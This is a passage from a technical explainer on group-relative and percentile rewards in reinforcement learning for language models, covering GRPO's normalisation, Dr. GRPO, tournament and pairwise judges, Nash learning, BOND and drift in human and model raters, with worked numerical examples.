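The first step holds because multiplying a probability by the gradient of its logarithm gives the gradient of the probability. The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works through the same derivation fragment by fragment for a language model.

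In the example about the sky, B's advantage turns negative once the average raw reward passes 5, but B would lose probability even without the subtraction, because C's raw reward has been higher since training began. Suppose training has moved the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70, for an average reward of 5.55. If each answer has its own adjustable score inside the model, the expected change in B's score is proportional to 0.25 × (5 − 5.55) ≈ −0.14 with or without the subtraction. Without it, each sampled B still pushes B's score up, but C gets a stronger push more often, and any probability C gains has to come from the other answers.

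GRPO breaks the condition on b slightly, because each answer's own reward is part of the group mean. The correction is small and exact:

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(R_i - \bar R_{-i}\big)$$

$\bar R_{-i}$ is the mean reward of the other answers, which does not depend on answer i, so the derivation applies to it. In a group of eight, including answer i in the mean shrinks the expected update to seven-eighths of what it would be otherwise. This factor is the same for every answer and every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate corrects for it.

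### Level cancels, spacing remains

Adding a constant to all the rewards on a prompt raises the group mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so every advantage stays the same. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This result is stronger than the lemma of Rafailov and colleagues, which concerns the best policy under a KL penalty, because here every training update is the same with or without the constant.

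A judge who takes two points off every answer to a prompt therefore has no effect on training. Taking ten points off only the answers that contain a factual error does affect training, because it widens the gap between A and B in the example from 3 to 13. An absolute standard can affect the policy only through such differences between the answers the policy gives. If every answer in a group contains the error, the ten-point deductions cancel.

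### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the unit of the reward scale. In a group of eight answers about the sky, with four A, three B and one C, the mean raw reward is 3.63 and the standard deviation is 1.65. The advantages of A, B and C are −0.98, 0.83 and 1.44. If all the raw rewards were a hundred times smaller, the advantages would be the same. A group whose answers differ only in wording can therefore produce advantages as large as a group in which one answer is safe and another is dangerous.

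Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any extra weight a developer gives a high-stakes prompt by scaling up its rewards. Doubling all the rewards on a medical prompt, for example, also doubles their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. To give the prompt more weight, the developer has to multiply the advantages after the division. The order also matters for the KL penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that the division rescales a penalty included in the reward but not one added afterwards. In the second case, the balance between reward and penalty differs from prompt to prompt.

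Dividing by the group's standard deviation also limits the influence of a single extreme score, since no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), or 2.65 for a group of eight. If C's raw reward were 600, its advantage would rise only from 1.44 to 2.65. But the advantages of A and B would become −0.38 and −0.37, so the model would learn almost nothing from this group about the difference between a wrong answer and a correct one. Percentiles against a fixed population would preserve that difference.

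### The arcsine objective

With pass/fail rewards, the effect of the division has an exact form. Let p be the policy's pass rate on a prompt. In a large group the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The mean drops out of the expected update, as before, which leaves the gradient of the pass rate divided by the standard deviation:

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

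Davis and Recht (2025) derive this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives it differently and adds that the result applies to training on fresh answers. Training that reuses a batch of answers for several updates follows a more complicated objective.

Without the division, training would maximise the average pass rate, and a gain of one percentage point would count the same on every prompt. The division weights that gain in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight equals the difference between the advantages of a pass and a fail. *SPPO* (2026) gives these advantages as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The last column below applies Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups to a group of eight.

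| Pass rate | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Weight, large group | Weight, group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | −0.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | −0.10 | 10.05 | 2.61 |

The weights are symmetrical, so a prompt that the policy passes 99 per cent of the time counts as much as one it passes 1 per cent of the time. In a large group, each counts five times as much as a prompt that the policy passes half the time. In a group of eight, the ratio is only 1.4 because no advantage can exceed 2.65.

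Suppose a change to the model raises the pass rate on one prompt from 1 to 2 per cent and lowers it on another from 50 to 47 per cent. The average pass rate falls, but the arcsine objective rises because the first prompt gains 0.083 and the second loses 0.060. With groups of eight, the gain would be about 0.026 and the loss about 0.056, so training would discourage the change.

The best policy for any single prompt is still one that always passes, because the arcsine function increases with the pass rate p. Davis and Recht observe that with one prompt in the training set, maximizing any increasing function of p is the same problem, and that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum on many prompts too. The choice of function matters when training stops early, or when prompts share parameters and improving on one worsens results on another. Davis and Recht see no reason to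 prefer any other function to the plain pass rate, but they expect the best choice to vary with the task.

The objective does not move during training either. The weight on a prompt changes as its pass rate changes, in the way that the slope of a fixed curve changes along its length, and the checker's criterion stays where it was. With graded rewards the situation is less tidy. Two policies can have the same mean reward and different standard deviations, so in general no fixed objective has this gradient, and the rate at which training trades one prompt against another depends on how varied the current answers are. In a large group, each prompt's own update still points towards a higher mean raw reward. (Rewards made from ranks within the group are a different case, because ranking changes the gaps themselves.)

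### How much the reweighting matters

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the root-mean-square advantage 1 in every mixed group, however it splits. Practical guides often describe this division as a bias towards prompts that are almost decided. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that the small standard deviation of a group split seven to one inflates its advantages, and concludes that training nearly neglects contested prompts. But only the answer that differs from the rest gets an inflated advantage. If that answer is the only failure, its advantage is −2.65, while each of the seven passes gets 0.38.

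In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate that the whole update for pass/fail rewards equals the average gradient of the passing answers minus that of the failing ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the difference in gradients is equally large, a group split seven to one produces an update two-thirds the size of an evenly split group's. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would be 44 per cent of the size. The division therefore shrinks the gap between uneven and evenly split groups, but evenly split groups still produce larger updates.

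Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate on each problem over 64 attempts. They treated each problem as if a single parameter controlled its pass rate. In the limit of large groups, problems with a pass rate below 10 or above 90 per cent would receive 14 per cent of the total update without the division and 25 per cent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised their share only from 14 to 17 per cent.

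The same simulation tracked 6,000 artificial prompts over 150 steps. The quarter that were hardest at the start reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that difference may be due to step size. The standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is never above 0.5, so removing the division at least halves every update. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the reduction is nearly threefold for a group of eight with one passing answer, and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. The artificial prompts also shared no parameters, whereas training a real model on one prompt can improve or worsen its performance on another.

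### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues proposed removing the division. They call the division's effect a "question-level difficulty bias", and it is a bias if the goal is the highest average pass rate. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), uses $R_i - \bar R$ as the advantage. According to *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), Dr. GRPO's expected update for pass/fail rewards is exactly (G − 1)/G times the gradient of the pass rate, so each percentage point of pass rate counts equally again.

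Dr. GRPO also removes the division of each answer's loss by its length. In the original GRPO formula, this division gives a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. It therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter ones when they are correct, because a shorter correct answer is reinforced more per token.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Reasoning performance was similar, but under GRPO answers kept getting longer after the reward began to level off, and under Dr. GRPO wrong answers were much shorter. The experiment provides good evidence about the effect of dividing by length but little about dividing by the standard deviation, because it removed both divisions at once and the main result concerned length.

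### Errors in mixed groups

A group in which all answers pass or all fail has advantages of zero and produces no update. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study only the remaining, mixed groups, using pass/fail rewards and advantages that are not divided by the group's standard deviation. They prove that the mean of these groups overstates the true pass rate on hard prompts, which makes the advantages too low on average, and that the advantages are too high on easy prompts. They conclude that training underweights correct answers to hard prompts.

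A worked example makes the claim look less serious. Suppose the pass rate is 0.1 and each group has eight answers. A correct answer should have an advantage of 0.9 but gets 0.79 on average, which is seven-eighths of the right value. The same factor applies to every prompt, easy or hard. A wrong answer should have an advantage of −0.1. It averages −0.17 in groups that mix correct and wrong answers and gets 0 in groups where every answer is wrong. Its overall average is −0.09, which is also seven-eighths of the right value. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the average error is zero when all groups are counted.

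The error would matter if the program resampled the same prompt until it got a mixed group. Only about 8 per cent of groups of eight are mixed when the pass rate is 0.01, against 99 per cent when it is 0.5, so the program would give the hard prompt about 13 times as much weight for each percentage point of pass rate. Yang and colleagues' remedy tracks prompt difficulty across batches and adjusts the advantages to give hard prompts more weight. It raised scores on five mathematical benchmarks. Since the full average was already correct, the improvement probably comes from the extra weight on hard prompts rather than from correcting a bias.

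### Reinforcing the least bad answer

The most common complaint about group comparison is that when every answer in a group is bad, the best one still gets a positive advantage, so training makes that answer more likely.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) answer this complaint with a numerical example in *RLP*. Their model writes a short chain of reasoning before it predicts the next fragment of a text. The reward is the log-probability it gives the correct fragment minus the log-probability given by a slowly updated copy of the model that does no reasoning. A reward of zero means that the model predicted the fragment as well as the copy did, and a negative reward means that the reasoning made the prediction worse. To compute the advantage, the method subtracts the group mean from each reward and multiplies the result by G/(G − 1), without dividing by the standard deviation.

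The example has four chains of reasoning, all harmful, each with a probability of 0.25.

| Reward | Advantage | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.33 | 0.210 |
| −0.60 | −0.07 | 0.240 |
| −0.50 | 0.07 | 0.257 |
| −0.30 | 0.33 | 0.293 |

The fourth chain does harm but gains the most probability. The expected reward still rises from −0.550 to −0.528, because that probability comes from chains that do more harm. Hatamizadeh and colleagues show that for small steps the rate of improvement is proportional to the variance of the rewards, which can't be negative.

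The result would be the same without the comparison with the group. In the example, an update multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its advantage, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the program multiplies the raw rewards by G/(G − 1) without first subtracting the mean, every value is negative, but the four probabilities are the same because the mean cancels in the rescaling. Since the probabilities must sum to one, making the worse answers less likely makes the others more likely.

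The example continues for two more rounds, in which the reward for the fourth chain, the least harmful of the four, rises to −0.10 and then to 0.05, so its reasoning becomes useful. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose these later rewards by hand, and their proof does not imply them. If the rewards stay at their first values, training gives the fourth chain 99 per cent of the probability after about 36 updates, and the expected reward settles near −0.30 because even the best of the four chains is still harmful.

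Suppose instead that the policy could also skip the reasoning, for a reward of 0. The same updates would eventually lead it to skip almost every time. Zero then works as an absolute standard because the policy can get it by skipping.

The complaint is valid in some circumstances, such as when a group contains no good answer even though the policy can produce one. If a good answer has a probability of 0.01, it will be missing from 92 per cent of groups of eight, and in those groups training raises the probability of the best answer sampled. The average update over all groups still favours the good answer, but a short training run may sample it too rarely to benefit.

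A judge's distinctions between bad answers can also be meaningless. The guarantee concerns the raw reward, so if four wrong answers differ only in formatting, training improves the formatting of wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. For the four rewards above, it gives advantages of −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. If the differences between the rewards were a hundred times smaller, and perhaps just noise, GRPO would still give the same advantages, while those in *RLP* would be a hundred times smaller.

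Developers can also misread a positive advantage as a sign that an answer is fit to use, when it only shows that the answer scored above its group's average. Where fitness for use matters, developers need either raw rewards that measure it or a correctness rule added to the group comparison.

### When every answer fails

A strict pass/fail checker avoids the complaint, because a group of eight failures has no least bad member to reward. But the group also produces no update, so the model learns nothing from it. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 per cent of Big-Math problems would produce no update with groups of eight, averaged over repeated sampling, and 17 per cent would produce none even with groups of 64.

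*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) attributes a failed training run to groups of answers that gave no training signal. Mendi and Bent used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak in a conversation between several people and when it should stay quiet. On a measure that weights both decisions equally, the model scored 0.536 before training and 0.520 or 0.549 afterwards, depending on the reward, which is within the variation between runs. Where the model was confidently wrong, all its sampled answers chose the same action, so nothing pushed it towards the other. However, changes that gave an estimated five to ten times as much effective training signal did not improve the results, so groups without a signal may not be the whole explanation.

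A fixed standard would not help such a model much. Suppose it makes the wrong choice with probability 0.999, and a single parameter, the log-odds of the right choice, controls the decision. A fixed penalty of 1 for each wrong choice updates the model even when all eight answers are wrong, but each answer moves the log-odds by only 0.001 times the learning rate. Group comparison moves the log-odds by nearly the same amount on average, with the movement concentrated in the rare groups that contain a right choice. Learning is slow either way because the model almost never makes the right choice.

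## What happens when the reference population is the model's own recent output?

Some training methods rank each new result among the model's own recent results, so the comparison group improves as the model does. Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Ranked Reward* before anyone applied it to language models. They trained an agent to pack boxes into the smallest possible bin. Its raw reward was the surface area of an ideal cube divided by that of the bin it needed, so a perfect packing scored 1.

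### A threshold from recent results

The training program keeps a buffer of the raw rewards from the last 250 problems, which covers five iterations of 50 problems each. It uses a percentile of these rewards, such as the 75th, as a threshold. A result above the threshold earns 1 and a result below it earns −1. With the 75th percentile, the agent has to beat three-quarters of its recent results to earn a positive reward, however good those results were.

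A result that equals the threshold earns 1 or −1 at random. If ties always earned 1, an agent could collect the full reward by repeating its usual result. On average, the random reward has the same effect as counting a tie as half a win.

A perfect packing always earns a reward of 1. Without this exception, an agent that had learned to pack perfectly would tie with its own threshold and lose half the time. Once more than a quarter of recent results are perfect, the 75th percentile is 1, and only perfect packings earn a positive reward. The standard is then fixed, so the average reward can rise with the share of perfect packings. The exception works here because Laterre and colleagues made each problem by cutting up a square or cube, which guarantees that a perfect packing exists. In most practical packing problems nobody knows the best possible score, so the threshold would keep moving.

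The moving threshold improved the raw reward, an absolute measure of quality, on three-dimensional problems with 10 to 50 boxes. Networks trained with the 50th percentile as their threshold achieved average raw rewards of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for networks trained directly on the raw reward. On two-dimensional problems there was almost no difference. Laterre and colleagues suggest that ranking helps because the best imperfect packing can score 0.96, which is close to the perfect score of 1. A threshold between the two scores increases the difference in reward from 0.04 to 2.

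The buffer mixes results from different problems, so the agent can earn −1 on a hard problem even after packing it well. Laterre and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise. Methods for language models usually avoid this noise by comparing answers to the same prompt.

### Why the average stays at one half

Suppose the reference population for a prompt is the current policy's own answers. The average percentile reward is then the policy's win rate against itself. If y and Y are two independent answers from the same policy, each is equally likely to be the better one, so

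$$P\big(r(y) > r(Y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(r(y) = r(Y)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When results are scored against the model's own recent output, the average reward stays around one half, whether the policy always answers badly or always answers well. A plot of average reward during training is therefore flat even if the policy is improving or getting worse. Similarly, about a quarter of results beat a threshold set at the 75th percentile throughout training, at least until perfect scores become common. If the population lags behind the policy, the average can rise slightly above one half, but this reflects only recent progress.

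The policy can still learn, because each update compares the answers with the current population. In the sky example, answers A, B and C start with percentile rewards of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.95. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives advantages of −0.25, 0.20 and 0.45, so B and C become more likely. The new policy would win more than half of its comparisons with the old one, but the program then draws a new population from the new policy, and the average reward returns to 0.5.

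Developers need a fixed comparison to see progress. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that its reward curve can't show whether training has converged, and measures progress on a separate benchmark. A stored sample of the initial policy's answers would also work.

### The three answers later in training

Suppose training has moved the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. The trained policy wins 85 per cent of comparisons against the initial policy and 50 per cent against itself. The percentile rewards have changed as follows.

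| Answer | Raw reward | Percentile at the start | Percentile later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| B | 5 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| C | 6 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Answer B is as correct as before, but its percentile has fallen from 0.70 to 0.175. That is below the average, so training now makes B less likely. Raw rewards would have the same effect at this point, since B scores 5 and the average raw reward is 5.55.

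The percentile gaps have changed too. B and C are now 0.475 apart, up from 0.25, although their raw scores still differ by 1. A and B are now 0.15 apart, down from 0.45, although their raw scores still differ by 3. The percentile gap between neighbouring answers is half their combined probability. As A becomes rare, the reward puts less weight on the distinction between a wrong answer and a correct one, and more on the distinction between two correct answers.

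The order of the answers stays the same. If the scorer is fixed and transitive (an answer that beats B also beats everything B beats), a higher raw reward gives a higher percentile in any population that contains the answers. C is the best answer throughout, and without a KL penalty, training moves the model towards always giving C.

With a KL penalty, the changed spacing affects the final policy, because training settles where the penalty's pull towards the initial probabilities balances the percentile rewards. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that exactly one such balance exists when the policy is its own comparison group. With β = 0.1 and the penalty still tied to the initial policy, the result differs clearly from training against a frozen population.

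| Answer | Initial policy | Trained against the initial policy's answers | Trained against its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.246 | 0.029 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.943 |

Training against its own answers makes the policy give the best answer more often, but it also gives the wrong answer, A, about eight times as often. By then A and the short correct answer, B, are both rare. B still ranks above A, but their percentiles differ by only 0.03. This gap only just outweighs the penalty's pull towards the initial policy, which gave A more often than B, so the two answers end up about equally common.

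### When preferences form a cycle

Pairwise judges compare two answers without having to score either, so their preferences can form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* shows this with three equally common types of people. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. One type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Across the population, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, each with probability two-thirds.

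In this case, the best answer depends on the comparison group. Against a policy that always gives answer 1, the best answer is 2. Once training has moved the policy to 2, the best answer is 3, and after that it is 1 again. Freezing the population would stop the cycle, but the winner would then depend on which answers the population happened to contain.

Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

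$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In the cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time, and every answer then has a win rate of one half against the policy. If a fixed scorer ranks all answers, the equilibrium policy gives the top answer every time, as before.

The equilibrium also responds smoothly to changes in the population. If the type that prefers 2 to 1 becomes slightly more or less common, the equilibrium shifts only slightly from equal thirds. By contrast, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs gives answer 1 the highest score when that type is slightly less common and answer 2 the highest score when it is slightly more common, so a policy that maximises this score switches entirely from one answer to the other.

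The opponent changes during Nash learning, but the target equilibrium stays fixed because it depends only on the judge and, if there is a penalty, the reference model. Simple learning rules may circle this equilibrium without reaching it. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, instead compares the policy with a blend of itself and the initial model. After T exact updates, the policy's KL distance from the penalised equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, it takes 800 updates to bring this bound below 1 nat.

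An equilibrium policy isn't necessarily a good one. If all three answers in the cycle contained the same factual error, the equilibrium would still divide its probability equally among them.

### When single-answer scores bunch together

Judges that score answers one at a time often give similar answers nearly the same score. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents that plan trips and write research reports. As the agents improve, their scores can bunch between, say, 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When the judge scored each answer in an example group repeatedly, the scores for a single answer varied about as much as the scores for different answers.

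GRPO's division by the standard deviation spreads out bunched scores, but it also amplifies the judge's noise. If the standard deviation of the noise is 90% of that of the observed scores, only about a fifth of the variance in the observed scores reflects real differences in quality.

Turning these scores into ranks wouldn't remove the noise, because the ranks would come from the same noisy scores. Any improvement has to come from new information, and ArenaRL gets it by showing the judge two answers side by side. The judge follows a rubric that covers the agent's reasoning and use of tools as well as its final answer. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The program then ranks the group of N answers from 0 (best) to N − 1 (worst) and gives each the reward

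$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

before applying GRPO's usual standardisation.

Comparing every pair of answers takes a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues tried five tournament designs with groups of eight. They measured the resulting models by their win rate against stored answers from closed-source models on Open-Travel, a set of 250 travel requests. Comparing all 28 pairs gave a win rate of 32.9 per cent. A seeded knockout tournament reached 32.5 per cent with 14 comparisons. It first compares each answer with one that the policy produces without random sampling, then uses the results to keep strong answers apart in the early rounds. A double-elimination tournament with random pairings also used 14 comparisons but reached 30.2 per cent. A Swiss tournament, which pairs answers with similar records, reached 28.3 per cent, and comparing each answer only with the one produced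 without random sampling reached 27.8 per cent.

The main experiments used the seeded knockout, with groups of 16 for travel and writing and groups of 8 for research. All models started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which the researchers first trained on example answers. GRPO and the related method GSPO used scores for individual answers. The win rates below for research count only cases where the model produced a valid answer.

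| Method | Travel win rate (%) | Research win rate (%) | Valid research answers (%) | Average writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17 | 73.6 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21 | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99 | 80.3 |

Training on relative positions clearly raised performance against a fixed comparison group. The table is weaker evidence of why, because the judge for GRPO and GSPO saw only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also saw the steps that led to it. The training judge, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two evaluation judges, although the automated evaluations agreed with human ones in 73.9 per cent of cases.

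*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, helps to separate these explanations. It tested Pref-GRPO, which compares every pair of answers but shows the judge only the final answers. Pref-GRPO reached 32.2 per cent on Open-Travel, compared with 16.4 per cent for GRPO with the same starting model and judge. Side-by-side comparison therefore seems to explain much of the gain. It also takes more calls to the judge. For eight groups of 16 answers, GRPO needs 128, ArenaRL's knockout needs 240 and comparing every pair needs 960.

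### Repeated tournaments for research reports

Tournament-GRPO applies a similar idea to long research reports, running several tournaments for each group of eight answers. An answer earns a point for every round it survives. After the last tournament, the program rescales the point totals so that the highest in the group becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, then adds a separate reward for correct formatting.

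Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten versions of this reward, varying the number of tournaments and the size of the matches. A larger Qwen model acted as judge, using rubrics that stayed fixed during training. The table shows overall scores on Deep Research Bench, where the model scored 32.1 before training. GDPO trains a model on several rewards at once, here one for each rubric criterion.

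| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per answer, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| A score for each criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| A score for each criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten versions | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, worst to best version | 41.2–52.3 | 46.0–55.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 4.52 points is the best tournament version's lead over the all-pairs reward at 1,100 steps. On average, the ten tournament versions beat GDPO, which scores answers one at a time, by only about one point, and four of them scored below it. More tournaments should make the rewards less noisy, but the results didn't improve steadily. With two-answer matches, the score was 50.2 for one tournament, 53.0 for two, 47.8 for three, 55.0 for four and 53.8 for eight. Each version had a single training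 run, so chance may account for several points.

The case for relative rewards is stronger early in training. At 600 steps, Yang and colleagues used a model other than the training judge to evaluate the versions trained with four-answer matches and one to four tournaments. These scored 38.6 to 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the all-pairs reward and 33.5 for the best single-answer method, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the training judge. The differences were much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, where the tournament versions scored 51.1 to 52.5 and the best single-answer method scored 50.6.

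### Full-size rewards for small differences

Ranks can also give trivial differences too much weight. With 16 answers and no ties, standardised ranks always produce the same 16 advantages, from −1.63 to 1.63 in equal steps, whether the answers are all excellent, all terrible or nearly identical.

If the judge chooses randomly among near-copies, the damage is limited, because each answer is as likely to rank high as low. The updates cancel on average and only add noise. The effects of a consistent preference add up instead. If 16 answers are equally good and the judge always favours the longer one, the longest answer gets an advantage of 1.63, the same as the only correct answer would get in a group of wrong ones.

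GRPO's division has much the same effect on bunched scores, but a developer who trains on scores can leave it out, as Dr. GRPO does. A developer who trains on ranks can't undo the effect this way, because ranks don't record the size of the differences. Leaving out the division doesn't reliably solve the problem of bunched scores, however. In the Tournament-GRPO experiments at 1,100 steps, Dr. GRPO did better than GRPO with one overall score per answer (37.4 against 32.1) but worse with a score for each criterion (37.5 against 41.2).

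In an example from Yang and colleagues, ranking may have exaggerated the difference between two answers. Both answered a request for a methodology for studying poor sanitation in South African low-cost housing, and both proposed plausible studies that combined surveys with interviews. One was better organised and described its participants in more detail, while the other included some garbled phrases, such as the heading "Queenship and Reliability". Their tournament rewards were 1 and 0, the largest possible difference.

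The points in this example also suggest that the judge was inconsistent. The program ran two knockout tournaments among eight answers, and a champion earns three points. The highest total in the group was three, so neither champion won a match in the other tournament. A judge with a fixed, transitive ranking would have picked the same champion twice, so either this judge's verdict on the same pair of answers varied or its preferences formed a cycle. Rescaling the totals to run from 0 to 1 removed the evidence of this inconsistency from the rewards that the training algorithm received.

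### Frozen and updated populations compared

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) compared frozen and updated populations directly in *BOND*. Their method trains a policy to imitate Best-of-N, so that one answer from the policy is as good as the best of N from the reference model. They show that the Best-of-N policy is optimal when the reward is the logarithm of an answer's percentile and the KL penalty has strength 1/(N − 1).

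In the frozen version, the reference model stays the same and N is 4, 8 or 16. In the updated version, the policy imitates the best of two or four answers from a recent copy of itself, which is replaced every 1,000 steps. With a fixed scorer, the order of the answers never changes, and repeated rounds should have the same effect as a larger N. An answer at the 70th percentile of the original population is at the 49th percentile of a Best-of-2 population, because the better of two draws falls below it only if both do, and 0.7² = 0.49. After another round it is at the 24th percentile, since 0.7⁴ = 0.24, as if the policy had imitated Best-of-4 from the start.

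The experiment matched this prediction. On news summaries, the average raw reward levelled off under the frozen version, sooner for smaller N, but kept rising under the updated version. Updating the population moved the policy further from the initial model, but at equal KL divergence from that model, the two versions performed about equally well. Google DeepMind used a version of this method, with a gradually updated population, to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

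BOND updates the KL penalty's reference model along with the comparison population, and updating the reference model alone is enough to keep a policy changing. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates that, with pass/fail rewards, each round, if solved exactly, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), where β is the penalty's strength. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with a penalty a tenth as strong, even though the reward involves no ranking. *ADPO* (2025) compared fixed and updated references of this kind. Updating helped in three of four noisy settings, but the fixed reference was slightly better when the data changed between training and testing.

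*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* keeps the penalty tied to the initial model and changes only the opponent, so it better isolates the effect of the population. On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy trained against itself beat one trained against the frozen initial model in 78.9 per cent of comparisons. It also beat the initial model 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for the policy trained against that model.

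The sky example shows how this can happen. At β = 0.1, the policy trained against its own answers beats the initial policy 92 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the policy trained against the initial policy's answers. It also moves further from the initial policy, 1.96 nats instead of 1.38, because the growing gap between B and C outweighs the same penalty. Some of the advantage in the summary experiment may also come from an effectively weaker penalty.

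The best opponent in that experiment was a blend with a small weight on the initial model. With a weight of one-eighth, the policy beat the one trained purely against itself 59 per cent of the time. Ordinary training on a reward model, with no opponent, did about as well as training against itself. The researchers used the same untuned settings for all the Nash methods. They present the results as a demonstration, not as proof that any method is superior.

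## Do judges and rubrics keep the same criteria during training?

When a judge ranks all answers consistently, percentiles and group comparisons change the spacing between rewards but not the order of the answers. The order changes only if the judge's criteria do. In the sky example, a judge who came to value brevity over completeness would rank B above C, and training would then make the shorter answer, B, more likely and the fuller answer, C, less likely. Percentile rewards would not prevent this, because the program calculates them from the judge's new order.

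Criteria sometimes change by accident, as when a marker grows stricter over a long day. Some developers also deliberately replace a rubric's criteria with harder ones once every answer satisfies them, because the training algorithm can then no longer use the scores to choose which answers to reinforce.

### How human standards drift

Testers use the term "rater drift" for a gradual change in a marker's severity. Its effect on training depends on which scores the program compares. Suppose a judge becomes one point stricter and gives A, B and C raw rewards of 1, 4 and 5 instead of 2, 5 and 6. If the judge scores a whole GRPO group at the new severity, the one-point drop cancels out. If the program compares the new scores with reference scores stored before the change, the percentile rewards drop from 0.25, 0.70 and 0.95 to 0, 0.50 and 0.70. The order of the answers stays the same in both cases,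 but it may change if the judge becomes stricter partway through a group. For example, a judge who became two points stricter after scoring B but before scoring C would give B a 5 and C a 4, reversing their order. Exam boards can use statistical linking to correct for differences in severity if they can estimate those differences.

People's criteria can drift when the mix of cases they judge changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, this share fell from 50 to 6 per cent between trials 200 and 350. By the last 200 trials, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling some dots blue that they had earlier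 called not blue, while the other students' judgements hardly changed.

Asking students to be consistent did not prevent the shift, even when they were offered money. In a version with 91 students, the researchers asked some of them to judge the same colour the same way throughout. They made the same request of others, and also offered them a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The shift, measured by a coefficient in the statistical model, was 22.0 with no special instructions, 27.8 with the request alone and 15.3 with the request and the bonus. The bonus therefore seems to have reduced the shift by about 30 per cent, while the request alone did not reduce it.

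Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the shift reverses when people learn after each dot whether they were right. They analysed the responses of 51 people. As the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 per cent, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as before, but fewer with it. In a pilot experiment, the effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.6 without feedback and 1.2 in the opposite direction with it. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they are answering "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious.

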